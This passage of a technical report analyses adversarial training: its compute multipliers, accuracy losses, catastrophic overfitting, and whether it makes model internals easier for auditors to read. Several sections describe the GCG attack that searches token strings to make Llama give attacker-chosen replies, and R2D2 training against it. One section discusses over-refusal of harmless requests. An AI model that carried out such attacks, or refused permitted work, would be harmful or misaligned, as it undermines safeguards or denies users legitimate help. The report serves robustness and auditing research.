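The multiplier can also be higher when developers freeze a model's weights and train only a small add-on, called an adapter, as they often do in fine-tuning. An ordinary training step then takes only about 4ND of compute, because it skips the gradients for the frozen weights, but the attack takes as much as before. With ten attack steps and two losses, the total falls slightly, from 52ND to 48ND, but that is 12 times the compute of ordinary fine-tuning. A reported multiplier is therefore hard to interpret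 without knowing what kind of ordinary training it is measured against.

### The ninefold figure for image classifiers

Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, report that the usual recipe for adversarial training on CIFAR-10 takes nine times as much compute per step as ordinary training. Using a software tool that counts operations, they found that an adversarial training step takes as much compute as 27 forward passes, compared with about 3 for an ordinary step.

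The ten attack steps account for 20 of the 27, since each consists of a forward pass and an input gradient that takes the same amount of compute. Running the clean image through the network before the attack starts adds one more. The recipe's loss, TRADES, penalises the classifier for giving different answers to the clean image and the attacked one. The attack alters the image to increase that difference, so it needs the clean answer first. Training on the pair of images takes the remaining 6, with two forward passes and a backward pass over both images that takes as much compute as four forward passes.

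The formula gives almost the same result. It counts 20 forward passes for the attack and 6 for training on two losses, and 26 divided by 3 is 8.7. The extra clean pass brings the total to 27 and the multiplier to nine. Bartoldson and colleagues point out that a more efficient program could avoid that pass by reusing the clean answer, which would lower the multiplier to 8.7. Their networks classify small pictures and Elimadi's predicts text, but the multipliers are nearly identical because both recipes use ten attack steps and train on clean and attacked inputs.

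### Why attacks on real text cost far more

These counts apply to attacks on pixels, embeddings and activations. Searching for real tokens takes much more compute. The best-known search method, Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), adds a string of tokens to a prompt and improves it one token at a time until the model gives the reply the attacker wants. At each step, GCG uses a gradient to shortlist promising replacements for each token in the string. The gradient only roughly predicts the effect of a replacement, because gradients describe small changes and swapping a token is a large one. So GCG builds several hundred candidate strings, each with one token replaced, runs the model on all of them, and keeps the best.

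Beyer, Scholten and colleagues (2025), in *Sampling-Aware Adversarial Attacks Against Large Language Models*, counted the operations for Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta with about eight billion parameters. With 512 candidates, one GCG step took 3.3 × 10¹⁴ operations on average, which is what the model needs to read a little over 40 tokens for each candidate. Writing a 256-token reply took 3.8 × 10¹² operations. They put the ratio of the two at 92. A full attack on a single prompt runs for up to 250 steps in their setup, which takes as much compute as writing about 23,000 replies.

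A ten-step attack on the embeddings of a 512-token text takes about 1.5 × 10¹⁴ operations on the same model, less than half as many as one GCG step.

Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024) nevertheless trained a model this way in *HarmBench*, a benchmark of harmful requests. Their method, R2D2, trains a language model to keep refusing such requests under GCG attack. They found that GCG took 20 minutes to produce one attacked prompt for a seven-billion-parameter model on an A100, a data-centre chip that Nvidia released in 2020. They updated the model 500 times, using eight attacked prompts each time, so generating every prompt from scratch would have taken more than 1,300 hours on one chip.

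R2D2 avoids most of this by keeping a pool of 180 attacked prompts. For each update, it draws eight prompts from the pool, improves them with five more GCG steps against the current model, trains on them and puts them back. Every 50 updates, it resets a fifth of the pool to keep the attacks varied. Even so, fine-tuning one small model on one narrow kind of behaviour for 500 updates took 16 hours on eight A100s, or 128 chip-hours.

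This compute requirement led Xhonneux and Günnemann to attack embeddings instead. By their count, R2D2 needs 2,565 forward passes and 5 backward passes for each attacked example, and almost all of the forward passes test 512 candidates in each of the five steps. Their own method needs 10 of each, or about 128 times fewer passes per example. They put the difference for a whole training run at a factor of 299, but this assumes that R2D2 makes 2,000 updates, and Mazeika and colleagues reported 500. Correcting only for that would reduce the factor to about 75. Running times suggest a gap larger than 75. Each update in the embedding method took 3.2 seconds on one A100, so its 780 updates would take about 42 minutes, compared with 128 chip-hours for R2D2.

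He and colleagues compared the methods under more similar conditions by training classifiers built on Llama 3.1 8B. Their version of R2D2 generates attacks in rounds and spreads the compute used for the search over all the examples it trains on. The table gives their operation counts for each 512-token example. The row for ordinary training and the multiples are based on the 6ND rule and their figure of 7.5 billion parameters.

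| Training method | Operations per example (trillions) | Multiple of ordinary training |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, all parameters | 23 | 1 |
| Latent attack, 8 steps | 167 | 7.2 |
| Embedding attack, 10 steps | 184.5 | 8.0 |
| R2D2 | 3,750 | 163 |

The embedding attack takes 8.0 times the compute of ordinary training, rather than 8.7, because that run trained only an adapter. The latent attack takes less compute mainly because it used fewer steps. It also saves a little because its gradient only has to go back as far as the attacked layer, but with ten steps it would still have taken about 8.5 times the compute of ordinary training.

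R2D2's compute multiple depends heavily on how many training examples the compute for each search is spread over. The same calculation gives about 35 and 40 for two smaller models, compared with 163 for Llama. This is partly because Llama was trained on half as many examples per round, since larger batches risked ruining its accuracy on clean text.

A developer who only wants to help auditors has no clear reason to train on attacks on real text. The evidence that adversarial training tidies a language model's internals comes from attacks on embeddings, so the relevant compute multiplier for now is 8.7. Training on real rewritten text might become necessary if embedding attacks turn out not to keep a model's features steady when someone rewords a prompt. The extra compute would then depend on how the developer produced the rewrites. Looking up synonyms takes little compute, but a search like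 GCG could multiply training compute by about another 20, going by the Llama figures.

### Time and memory

Besides adding operations, adversarial training makes a run take longer. The attack steps have to run one after another, because each starts from the altered input that the last one produced. If an ordinary training run takes 90 days, an adversarial run on the same chips with an M of 8.7 would take about 780 days, or more than two years. By then, other developers would have released several generations of models.

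Using more chips would shorten the run, but probably not in proportion. A developer could divide each batch of text among 8.7 times as many chips, but each chip would then have much less to do between data exchanges and would spend more of its time waiting. The developer could instead use larger batches and fewer updates, but beyond a certain batch size the model learns less from each token, so the run would need more text to reach the same result.

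The measured times also show that operation counts only roughly predict how long an attack takes. He and colleagues timed embedding and latent attacks with eight steps each. The two need about the same number of operations, but the embedding attack took 21% longer on a model with 1.4 billion parameters and 33% longer on one with 3 billion. Some of this difference may arise because the timings don't cover exactly the same part of each program. They found another mismatch between counted operations and measured time, and attributed it to fixed overhead such as starting each calculation on the chip, waiting for calculations to finish and moving data. An attack made of many short steps incurs this overhead repeatedly.

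Memory should be less of a problem. Each attack step can reuse the memory of the one before, so ten steps need no more than one. The training step that follows uses a clean copy and an attacked copy of each text. Processing both at once takes about twice the memory for intermediate results, but no more for the model's parameters. Processing them in turn and adding up their gradients avoids this increase. He and colleagues measured peak memory of about 25 gigabytes for the smaller model and 51 to 56 for the larger one, but they didn't measure ordinary training, so the actual increase is unknown.

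### More data

M is the ratio of the compute used by an adversarial training step to that used by an ordinary step on the same data. If a robust model also needs more data, total compute rises by that factor too. A recipe with an M of 8.7 that needs twice as much text therefore takes more than 17 times as much compute as ordinary training.

Image classifiers do seem to need more data and compute to become robust. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training photographs, which is enough for an ordinary network to classify nearly all new pictures correctly. The most robust classifier that Bartoldson and colleagues trained processed 500 million pictures, including repeats, drawn from 300 million different ones generated by other AI models. This training took more than 10²¹ operations. They estimate that training Llama 7B, an early language model from Meta, took about 4 × 10²² operations, based on its 6.7 billion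 parameters and a trillion training tokens. So training a robust classifier to sort tiny pictures into ten classes took at least a fortieth of the compute used to train a general-purpose language model, not counting the compute used to generate the pictures.

This doesn't apply directly to auditing. Bartoldson and colleagues were trying to set a record for robustness, and they raised the best accuracy on attacked images from 71% to 74%. The last few points of robustness probably take the most compute, and an auditor may not need them. Elimadi measured benefits in GPT-2 without using any extra text, and nobody has tested whether more text would have increased them. A frontier developer might also have trouble finding more text if the ordinary version of its model already uses most of the good text available.

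### Finding the right budget

Producing one robust model usually requires training several, because nobody knows in advance which perturbation budget ε will work. If ε is too small, the model hardly changes, and if it is too large, the model loses too much of its ordinary ability. Xhonneux and Günnemann fine-tuned seven copies of the small open model Gemma, varying ε and one other setting. One copy became very robust but was no longer useful, while others ended up less robust than the original.

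An attack budget that works for one model may not suit another. One study used 10% of the average embedding length for two models, 5% for Mistral 7B and Llama 2 7B, and 7.5% for Zephyr 7B, even though Zephyr is a fine-tuned version of Mistral. In another study, which used latent attacks, each of the three models ended up with a different combination of layer and budget. Other settings may need adjusting too. Bartoldson and colleagues ran a separate study to choose the batch size and the learning rate, which sets how far each update moves the parameters, and found that both should change with the amount of data.

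Elimadi's six robust versions each took 8.7 times the compute of an ordinary one, so together they took as much as 52 ordinary ones. Two of the six failed the robustness check. Elimadi had also discarded an earlier model trained with a one-step attack, after finding that its loss was 1.20 under that attack and 24.70 under a ten-step one.

Checking the results also takes compute. At 20 minutes per prompt, running GCG on the 40 test prompts that Xhonneux and Günnemann used would take about 13 hours per model on one A100, compared with 42 minutes for the training itself. They limited themselves to 40 prompts because of the compute required, and all their experiments together still took at least 1,904 chip-hours. A developer training for auditability would also have to check whether each candidate model's internals had become easier to read. To do this, Elimadi fitted a separate SAE to every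 model, on 300 million tokens each time.

A developer would probably choose ε by trying different values on small models, rather than by training six full-size frontier models. If each of six pilot models needed 1% of the compute of an ordinary frontier run, before applying the multiplier for adversarial training, together they would use about half as much compute as that run. This is small compared with the compute for the final adversarial run, but the pilots only help if the best ε for a small model is also right for a large one. It may not be, since different values suited Mistral and Zephyr, two models of the same size and origin.

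## How much ordinary performance is lost?

The perturbation budget ε also determines how much worse a model becomes at its normal work. For image classifiers, the loss ranges from almost nothing to more than a third of the network's accuracy. In *Do Adversarially Robust ImageNet Models Transfer Better?*, Salman, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) trained several networks from scratch on ImageNet at ten different budgets and published each network's clean accuracy, meaning its accuracy on unattacked pictures. In the table below, ε limits the length of the whole alteration instead of the change to each colour value, and colour values run from 0 to 1. For a picture of 224 by 224 pixels, an ε of 3 is enough to change every colour value by about 2 levels out of 255.

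Gorton and Lewis later fitted their SAEs to these same ResNet-18 networks, so the loss in ordinary performance can be compared with the benefit. They published the SAE errors as curves, so the last column ranks the errors instead of giving their values.

| ε | ResNet-18 | ResNet-50 | ResNet-50, 2× width | ResNet-50, 4× width | SAE error on ResNet-18 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 69.79% | 75.80% | 76.97% | 77.91% | highest |
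| 0.01 | 69.90% | 75.68% | 77.25% | 78.02% | not measured |
| 0.03 | 69.24% | 75.76% | 77.26% | 77.87% | not measured |
| 0.05 | 69.15% | 75.59% | 77.17% | 77.77% | not measured |
| 0.1 | 68.77% | 74.78% | 76.74% | 77.64% | not measured |
| 0.25 | 67.43% | 74.14% | 76.21% | 77.10% | not measured |
| 0.5 | 65.49% | 73.16% | 75.11% | 76.52% | not measured |
| 1 | 62.32% | 70.43% | 73.41% | 75.51% | lower |
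| 3 | 53.12% | 62.83% | 66.90% | 69.67% | lower still |
| 5 | 45.59% | 56.13% | 60.94% | 65.20% | lowest |

ResNet-18 loses less than one percentage point of accuracy at budgets up to 0.05. Raising the budget from 0 to 1 lowers accuracy by 7.5 points, from 1 to 3 by another 9.2, and from 3 to 5 by another 7.5. The SAE error falls with each of these increases, but Gorton and Lewis tested no budgets between 0 and 1, so their results don't show whether a small budget such as 0.25 would bring much of the benefit.

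Some of the benefit may come from the loss of accuracy. At an ε of 5, ResNet-18 gets more than half of all pictures wrong. A network that distinguishes fewer things may have less to represent, so an SAE could reconstruct its activations more easily even if the remaining features were no cleaner. Researchers could test this by stopping an ordinary ResNet-18 early in training, at 62% or 53% accuracy, and measuring its SAE error. If the error were as low as in the adversarially trained networks, robustness would explain little of the benefit.

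ImageNet accuracy can also overstate the damage. Salman and colleagues reused their networks for other tasks, including CIFAR-10. When they froze a ResNet-18 and trained only a new final layer, the ordinary network reached 75.0% and a robust one reached 90.6%, although that robust network had scored only 52.5% on ImageNet. When they retrained the whole network, the robust one was still more accurate (97.0% against 96.1%). But a robust version of DenseNet-161, another common design, did better than the ordinary version on CIFAR-10 and worse at recognising breeds of pets (91.9% against 94.6%).

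More recent robust networks lose less clean accuracy. RobustBench, a public leaderboard, tests classifiers with AutoAttack, a standard combination of strong attacks. On CIFAR-10, where the attack may change each colour value by up to 8 out of 255, the leading network, by Bartoldson and colleagues, has 93.7% clean accuracy and 73.7% robust accuracy. The leaderboard's ordinary network has 94.8% and 0%, and the original network of Mądry and colleagues has 87.1% and 44.0%. The loss of clean accuracy has therefore shrunk from 7.6 points to 1.1, while robust accuracy has risen by about 30 points.

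The gap is wider on ImageNet. *VanillaBench* (2026) compares robust classifiers with ordinary ones of the same design and still finds a substantial loss. One of the strongest robust classifiers it covers, based on the image transformer Swin-L, has 78.8% accuracy on clean images and 62.1% when an attack may change each pixel value by up to 4 out of 255. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) tests two robust versions of the smaller Swin-B on 1,000 images with the same attack budget. One gets 75.3% on clean images and 38.8% under attack, while the other gets 79.1% and 53.1%. A better training method evidently improved both figures, so some of the measured loss comes from imperfect training rather than from robustness itself.

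A few entries on the CIFAR-10 leaderboard are more accurate on clean images than its ordinary network. One reaches 95.2% by combining a robust network with an ordinary one. That combination doesn't help an auditor, who would have to inspect the ordinary network as well.

### One reliable feature and many weak ones

Researchers disagree about why robustness reduces accuracy, and their explanations have different consequences for developers. *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) describes a simple task on which no classifier can be both very accurate and robust. Each example has a label y of +1 or −1, one reliable feature and d weak ones. The reliable feature equals the label 95% of the time. Each weak feature is a random number with mean ηy and standard deviation 1, where η is small.

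Suppose there are 10,000 weak features and η is 0.03. A single weak feature has the same sign as the label only 51.2% of the time. But most of the noise cancels out in the average of all 10,000, which has a standard deviation of 0.01. The average has the wrong sign only if it lands three standard deviations from its expected value, so a classifier that uses it is right 99.9% of the time. Ordinary training will therefore favour the weak features.

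An attacker who can change every feature by up to 0.06 can move each weak feature that far towards the wrong label. This shifts the weak features' average from 0.03 on the correct side to 0.03 on the wrong side, and the classifier's accuracy falls to about 0.1%. The reliable feature is always +1 or −1, so a change of 0.06 can't reverse it. A classifier that uses only this feature is right 95% of the time, with or without the attack. Robustness lowers ordinary accuracy by about five points in this example, and all of the lost accuracy came from patterns that an attacker can reverse.

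A cleverer classifier could not escape the trade-off. Take an example labelled +1 and attack it so that its weak features look like those of a −1. In 95% of cases, its reliable feature is still +1. The result looks exactly like a clean example labelled −1 whose reliable feature happens to be wrong, and 5% of clean examples are like that. The classifier must give the same answer to both, so it gets one of them wrong. This conflict affects 95% of attacked examples but only 5% of clean ones, so each point of clean error can buy at most 19 points of robust accuracy. In general, if the reliable feature is right with probability p and the clean error is e, then

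robust accuracy ≤ e · p / (1 − p)

If p is 0.95, a classifier with 99% clean accuracy can have at most 19% robust accuracy, and one with 96% clean accuracy can have at most 76%.

Tsipras and colleagues found similar behaviour on images of handwritten digits. Simple classifiers trained in the ordinary way were robust when they were given only features that correlated fairly well with the label. As the researchers added weaker features, clean accuracy rose and robustness fell.

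If this explains the losses of real networks, the lost accuracy came from the same faint patterns that make those networks hard to explain to people. A developer would not be able to recover it with more data, because the conflict is part of the task.

### Too little data

Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy*, object that it must be possible to be both accurate and robust, because people classify pictures correctly before and after the usual attacks, which are too small for them to notice. They argue that training on a limited number of examples causes the loss of accuracy.

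Their simplest illustration is a rule that multiplies three inputs by three weights and adds the results. Suppose the true weights on the first two inputs are 1 and 0. The only training example is (0, 0, 1), which fixes the third weight but does not determine the other two. The learner always picks the smallest weights that fit, so it sets both to 0, and its first weight is wrong by 1.

Adding the example (1, 1, 0) with its correct answer, 1, changes the smallest weights that fit to 0.5 and 0.5. The first weight has improved, but the second was exactly right before and is now wrong by 0.5. If the second input is usually large, with an average square of 10 compared with 1 for the first input, the average squared error rises from 1 to 0.25 × 1 + 0.25 × 10 = 2.75. Correctly labelled adversarial examples can also make a model worse in this way, because they change how it fills in whatever the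 data leave open. With enough examples to determine every weight, the error disappears.

On CIFAR-10, Raghunathan and colleagues found that the clean-accuracy gap between ordinary and adversarial training narrowed as they used more labelled images. They then added 500,000 images labelled by an ordinarily trained network, which raised the adversarially trained network's clean accuracy from 87.3% to 91.8% and its robust accuracy from 45.8% to 58.5%. Ordinary training gave 95.2% clean accuracy without the extra images and 96.4% with them, so the gap shrank from 7.9 points to 4.6.

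Tsipras and colleagues had reported what looks like the opposite trend. Adversarial training sometimes improved clean accuracy when they used very few training images, and the robust networks fell behind only as they added more. Raghunathan and colleagues cite theoretical work by Min and others that could explain both results. In that work, the gap first grows with the amount of data and then shrinks to nothing if attacks are weak, but some of it remains however much data there is if attacks are strong enough to change the correct answer.

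### Too little room

Gorton and Lewis propose that robust networks lose accuracy because they represent fewer features. Superposition lets a network work as if it were a larger one by packing features together. If becoming robust means packing them less tightly, the network must give some of them up. Gorton and Lewis consider this trade-off unavoidable if superposition is a primary cause of adversarial examples, which their experiments don't establish for real networks. The accuracy loss and the benefit to auditors would then both come from the network having fewer features.

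Elimadi's toy networks, which dropped their faint features when trained to be robust, fit both this explanation and that of Tsipras and colleagues. The faint features were easy to attack, but they also had to share 20 dimensions with all the other features. Giving the network 100 dimensions for its 100 features would help to separate the two causes, because if it still dropped the faint ones, lack of room could not be the reason. When each feature was present at most 2% of the time, robust and ordinary networks both kept all of them, so Elimadi left those cases out.

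### What would tell these explanations apart?

A developer could look for the cause of the performance loss by varying the amount of data and the size of the network separately. If the cause is too little data, more data should reduce the loss in a network of fixed size. If the network is too small, widening it should reduce the loss even with the same data. Neither change will remove the loss if the conflict is part of the task.

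On CIFAR-10, training data seem to matter most. The ordinary network on RobustBench is a WideResNet-28-10, and so are several of the robust ones. One of these, trained with 10 million synthetic pictures, has 93.7% clean accuracy and 63.9% robust accuracy. Raghunathan and colleagues got 87.3% and 45.8% from the same design without extra pictures, though training methods have also improved since then. The network trained with synthetic pictures has clean accuracy only about one point below the ordinary network's, so lack of capacity can explain little of the loss, although the ordinary network would probably have gained something from the synthetic pictures too. CIFAR-10 is an easy case because it has only ten classes, and Bereska and colleagues found signs that networks have spare capacity on easy tasks. Even the best robust network fails on 26% of attacked pictures, so it presumably still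 relies on some patterns that an attacker can change. Removing those as well could reduce clean accuracy further.

ImageNet results offer some support for the idea that networks with more capacity lose less performance. The three versions of ResNet-50 in the table above were trained on the same pictures in the same way and differ only in width. At an ε of 3, the normal width loses 13.0 points, double width loses 10.1 and quadruple width loses 8.2. This isn't decisive, because a wider network may also learn more from the same pictures. There is much less evidence about adding data, since 29 of the 30 robust ImageNet classifiers in *VanillaBench* used no extra training data.

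The best test for auditing would be to train ordinary and robust networks at several widths and with several amounts of data, then fit an SAE to each. If more data restored the accuracy and the SAE error stayed low, a developer could keep the network easier to audit without losing accuracy by using more compute. If the SAE error rose with the accuracy, the network would probably be recovering its performance by relearning the features that had made it hard to interpret.

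### What GPT-2 lost

In Elimadi's experiment, the most robust version of GPT-2 chose the right name 99.4% of the time, compared with 99.7% for OpenAI's original. But this test is too easy to reveal much, because it counts an answer as correct if the right name scores even slightly higher than the wrong one. A model could become much less sure of its answers without losing accuracy.

The second task, Greater-Than, is more sensitive. Given "The war lasted from 1743 to 17", a model should continue with a number above 43. The score is the total probability the model assigns to two-digit numbers above 43, minus the total for those at or below 43. It fell from 0.671 in the ordinary version to 0.442 in the most robust one. If both models assigned all their probability to two-digit numbers, the share on numbers at or below 43 would have risen from about 16% to 28%. OpenAI's original model scored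 0.706, so a further billion tokens of ordinary training lowered the score only slightly.

The loss may differ between the tasks because Greater-Than depends on the exact value of a number. Adversarial training teaches a model to give the same output when a token's embedding changes a little, and this may blur the distinction between 43 and 44 more than the one between the names Anna and Tom. If so, the loss in a frontier model might be concentrated in arithmetic, code and other work where a single token matters, but two tasks are far too few to establish this.

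Elimadi reports how much an attack raises each model's loss, but not the loss on ordinary text. Loss on ordinary text would matter a lot to a developer, because it summarises performance over all the text the model processes. The GPT-2 results also come from briefly adversarially training a finished model. Adversarial training from the start might reduce ordinary performance more, or it might give the model time to learn better ways of being robust.

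Adversarial training can also make chatbots over-refuse, which means turning down harmless requests because they resemble harmful ones. Adversarial training against misuse teaches a model to refuse a harmful request even after an attack has altered the embeddings or activations. In effect, the model learns to refuse everything within a distance ε of that request. A question about how to kill a frozen computer program may lie close to one about how to kill a person, and a larger ε makes the model more likely to refuse both. Training on helpful answers to harmless requests works against this, but if a harmless request and a harmful one are close enough for an attack to turn one into the other, the model can't respond correctly to both under attack.

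The risk of over-refusal comes mainly from what the model is trained to do under attack. Elimadi's recipe trains GPT-2 to keep predicting ordinary text, so it does not train the model to refuse. A developer who wanted only to help auditors could avoid this source of over-refusal by using that recipe before training the model to act as an assistant, though the later training might undo some of the robustness.

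### Would a small budget be enough?

Elimadi's six robust versions allow a rough comparison of performance loss and benefit at different strengths of training. In the table, α is the weight on attacked text, and the number of features is averaged over three SAEs. The last two columns show how many edges a circuit for the name task needs to reach 90% and 95% faithfulness.

| ε | α | Greater-Than score | Active features, name task | Edges for 90% | Edges for 95% |
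|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (ordinary) | 0 | 0.671 | 1,601 | 4,000 | 16,000 |
| 5% | 0.2 | 0.609 | 1,483 | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| 7.5% | 0.2 | 0.584 | 1,408 | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| 10% | 0.2 | 0.554 | 1,371 | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| 5% | 0.5 | 0.559 | 1,370 | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| 7.5% | 0.5 | 0.500 | 1,266 | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| 10% | 0.5 | 0.442 | 1,182 | 1,000 | 2,000 |

Mild adversarial training seems to bring most of the benefit for circuits. The mildest version lost only 0.062 on Greater-Than, about a quarter of what the strongest version lost, yet its circuit at 95% faithfulness was as small as the strongest version's. However, it needed 2,000 edges for 85% faithfulness, twice as many as the ordinary model, and it failed Elimadi's check for robustness against stronger attacks, as did the version with an ε of 7.5% and an α of 0.2.

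Among the versions that passed, the one with an ε of 5% and an α of 0.5 lost the least performance. Its circuits were as small as those of the strongest version at both levels, and it lost about half as much performance on Greater-Than.

The number of active features, by contrast, fell roughly in proportion to performance. In every version, each 0.01 lost on Greater-Than came with about 18 to 22 fewer active features on the name task. At least within this range, getting the shortest list of features therefore means accepting the largest loss. The steady ratio also suggests that the model may be losing features it was using for other work. Elimadi did not test which abilities the missing features supported.

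The ImageNet networks don't settle the question, because nobody measured SAE error at the budgets that reduced accuracy only slightly. Fitting SAEs to the networks Salman and colleagues already trained at budgets of 0.05 to 0.5 would provide those measurements without any new adversarial training. A small ε would preserve performance but wouldn't reduce compute, since a ten-step attack takes ten steps however large a change it is allowed to make.

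## Do cheaper training methods keep the benefit?

In the recipe used for GPT-2, with ten attack steps and training on both clean and attacked text, the attack takes 40 of every 52 operations, so it is the first place to look for savings. Researchers have tried generating the attack with almost no extra computation, cutting it to one step, replacing it with a penalty, and running it on a smaller copy of the model. A developer can also leave the attack out until the end of training. Most of this research aimed to improve robust accuracy, which a method can do without making a network's internals easier to read.

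### Using one backward pass twice

Once an ordinary backward pass has computed the gradients for the first layer's weights, computing the gradient for the pixels takes only one more small calculation. *Adversarial Training for Free!* (Shafahi, Xu and colleagues, 2019) therefore uses the same backward pass for both the attack and the weight update.

When a new batch of photographs arrives, the program adds the alteration left over from the previous batch and runs one forward and one backward pass. It uses the result both to change the weights to lower the loss and to move every colour value by the full budget ε in the direction that raises the loss. It then trims any total alteration that exceeds the budget. One attack step is too weak, so the program repeats this process m times on each batch, using the updated weights and alteration each time. To keep the total compute the same, it makes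 only 1/m as many passes through the whole dataset.

On CIFAR-10, the free method with m = 8 repeats took 785 minutes, compared with 780 for ordinary training and 5,418 for seven-step PGD training. Its robust accuracy was 46.8%, against 45.8% for the PGD network, and its clean accuracy was 86.0%, against 87.3%. The number of repeats matters, since robust accuracy was only 33.9% with m = 2. On CIFAR-100, the free method was more accurate than seven-step PGD on both clean and attacked images.

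"Free" training is poor value for a frontier model because the saving depends on having a dataset that training would otherwise go through many times. Training an image classifier might use each photograph 200 times, and those uses can be arranged as 25 groups of eight. A large language model usually trains on most of its text only once. With m = 8 and the same compute, it would train on only an eighth of the text. If the developer kept all of the text and repeated each batch eight times, the cost multiplier M would be 8, only slightly below the 8.7 of the ten-step recipe. The repeats also train the model, but eight updates on one text surely teach it less than one update on each of eight texts.

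### One step from a random start

In *Fast is better than free*, Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020) returned to Goodfellow and colleagues' one-step attack, which most researchers had dismissed as too weak to train on. They started it from a random alteration, as PGD does. On CIFAR-10, with changes to each colour value limited to 8 levels out of 255, the attack takes a single step of 10 levels from that random start, and the program then cuts any change larger than 8 back to 8.

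M is about 1.7 when training uses one attack step and only attacked images. Wong and colleagues put it at 2 because they count the attack as a full training step. The method doesn't depend on repeating the data, so the saving carries over to language models in principle. Training on clean text as well raises M to about 2.7, which is less than a third of the GPT-2 recipe's.

They describe the method as just as effective as training with PGD, but that rests partly on the 45.8% that Mądry and colleagues had reported with an older setup. When Wong and colleagues gave every method the same modern speed-ups and tested all of them with the same strong attack, seven-step PGD did better:

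| Training method | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| One step, random start | 83.8% | 46.1% | 12 |
| Free, m = 8 | 78.4% | 46.2% | 21 |
| PGD, seven steps | 82.5% | 50.7% | 69 |

Fast training took less than a fifth of the time, but robust accuracy was 4.6 points lower. That is a good tradeoff for most purposes, as long as the training doesn't collapse.

### Catastrophic overfitting

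Without the random start, the same one-step training produced a classifier with 85.2% clean accuracy and 0.00% robust accuracy. Wong and colleagues named this failure catastrophic overfitting. It happens suddenly and is easy to miss because the network still resists the one-step attack used in training, so the loss of robustness shows up only under a multi-step attack.

The same thing happened to the one-step language model that Elimadi discarded. Its loss under a ten-step attack was 24.70. Guessing uniformly among GPT-2's 50,257 tokens would give a loss of only 10.8, so the model was assigning high probability to wrong tokens.

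A one-step attack computes the gradient once and moves to the edge of the budget as though the loss rose in a straight line. A network can defeat the attack if its loss curves so that the point the attack reaches is safe while other points within the budget remain dangerous. Wong and colleagues suspected that the random start prevents this by making the attacked images more varied. Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020), in *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*, tested this with a ten-step attack modified to remove the variety. Robust accuracy was 50.6%, compared with 50.5% for the usual attack, so variety doesn't seem to matter much.

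Their explanation is that a random start makes the alteration shorter, and a straight line is a better approximation over a short distance. The calculated lengths fit the results of Wong and colleagues. If the random start is unrelated to the direction of the step, a step of 8 levels produces an alteration about 82% as long as the longest allowed, and a step of 10 produces one about 89% as long, and both of these worked. Robust accuracy was zero with a step of 16 from a random start and with a step of 8 from the unaltered image, both of which always take every colour value to its limit.

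A random start only partly solves the problem. In a CIFAR-10 experiment in *Prior-Guided Adversarial Initialization for Fast Adversarial Training* (2022), it delayed the collapse from about the 20th pass through the data to the 70th. Niu, Zhang and colleagues (2022) report in *Fast Adversarial Training with Noise Augmentation* that a random start works only for perturbation budgets up to about 8 out of 255.

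Andriushchenko and Flammarion proposed a more direct remedy called gradient alignment. If the loss really were a straight line within the budget, its gradient would point the same way everywhere in it. So they add a penalty to the training loss,

1 − cos( ∇ₓL(x), ∇ₓL(x + η) )

where η is a random alteration within the budget and cos is the cosine of the angle between the two gradients. The penalty is zero when the gradients agree and grows as they diverge. This extends one-step training to budgets of 16 out of 255, but Niu and colleagues put the cost at three to four times the training time. Going by those times, M rises from 1.7 to somewhere between 5 and 7, and seven-step PGD has an M of 5.7. The remedy therefore uses up most or all of the saving. They found that aligning the network's outputs instead of its gradients takes half as long and works better, and that adding noise to the training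 images may be enough by itself.

*Towards Understanding Fast Adversarial Training* (2020) proposes a fix that takes less compute. It attributes the success of fast training to the network's ability to recover from collapses, which the random start only assists. In its test, the program left out the random start and switched to PGD for a few batches whenever a collapse began. This preserved robust accuracy through several collapses, while ordinary fast training failed after about 15,000 batches. The program can detect a collapse by running a ten-step attack on one batch in every hundred, which on average adds about 7% of an ordinary training step to each update.

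Researchers haven't settled on one of these remedies. *SORA* (2026), a fast training method, still uses plain one-step training as a baseline for judging whether other methods avoid the collapse.

This collapse is a particular concern for auditors because many tools for inspecting a network rely on gradients, including saliency maps and the method that Elimadi used to rank a circuit's connections. In a collapsed network, the gradient at one point is a poor predictor of what happens a short distance away, so these tools could give misleading results even though the model was trained to be easier to audit.

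### Penalising the gradient instead of attacking

If an attack can change each number in an input by at most a small amount ε, the worst attack raises the loss by about ε times the sum of the gradient's absolute values. For example, suppose an input has three numbers, with gradients of 3, −1 and 0.5, and ε is 0.1. The worst attack raises the first and third numbers and lowers the second, which raises the loss by about 0.1 × (3 + 1 + 0.5) = 0.45.

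In *Structured Gradient-based Interpretations via Norm-Regularized Adversarial Training*, Gong, Dou and Farnia (2024) conclude that adversarial training with a limit ε on the change to each pixel is approximately ordinary training plus a penalty on the sum of the gradients' absolute values. The error in this approximation shrinks with ε². Such a penalty tends to push small gradients to zero and leave a few large ones, which would explain why robust networks have cleaner saliency maps. They also worked out how to change the attack's limits to produce other patterns. For example, limiting the change patch by patch favours maps that highlight whole patches over scattered dots.

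If the attack amounts to a penalty, a developer could apply the penalty directly and skip the attack. Ross and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Improving the Adversarial Robustness and Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks*, had already tried this with a slightly different penalty, minimising

L(θ, x, y) + λ ‖∇ₓL(θ, x, y)‖²

where λ sets the penalty's strength. To lower the penalty, the program has to work out how the input gradient would change if each weight changed, which means differentiating twice. In the operation counts used for M, the forward pass and the input gradient take 2ND each, and differentiating through both takes another 8ND. The total of 12ND makes M equal to 2. The measured training time per batch was slightly more than double.

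Their study is unusual in using human participants. Eleven people each looked at 30 pictures of digits that an attack had altered until a network classified them as a different digit. Without being told the original digit, they wrote down the most plausible and second most plausible readings of each picture. If a network's mistakes make sense to people, the participants should often name the digit the network predicted.

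| | Ordinary network | Network with gradient penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits: people preferred the network's reading | 2.0% | 16.4% |
| Handwritten digits: people found the mistake reasonable | 26.0% | 41.8% |
| House numbers: people preferred the network's reading | 40.0% | 46.3% |
| House numbers: people found the mistake reasonable | 63.3% | 81.5% |

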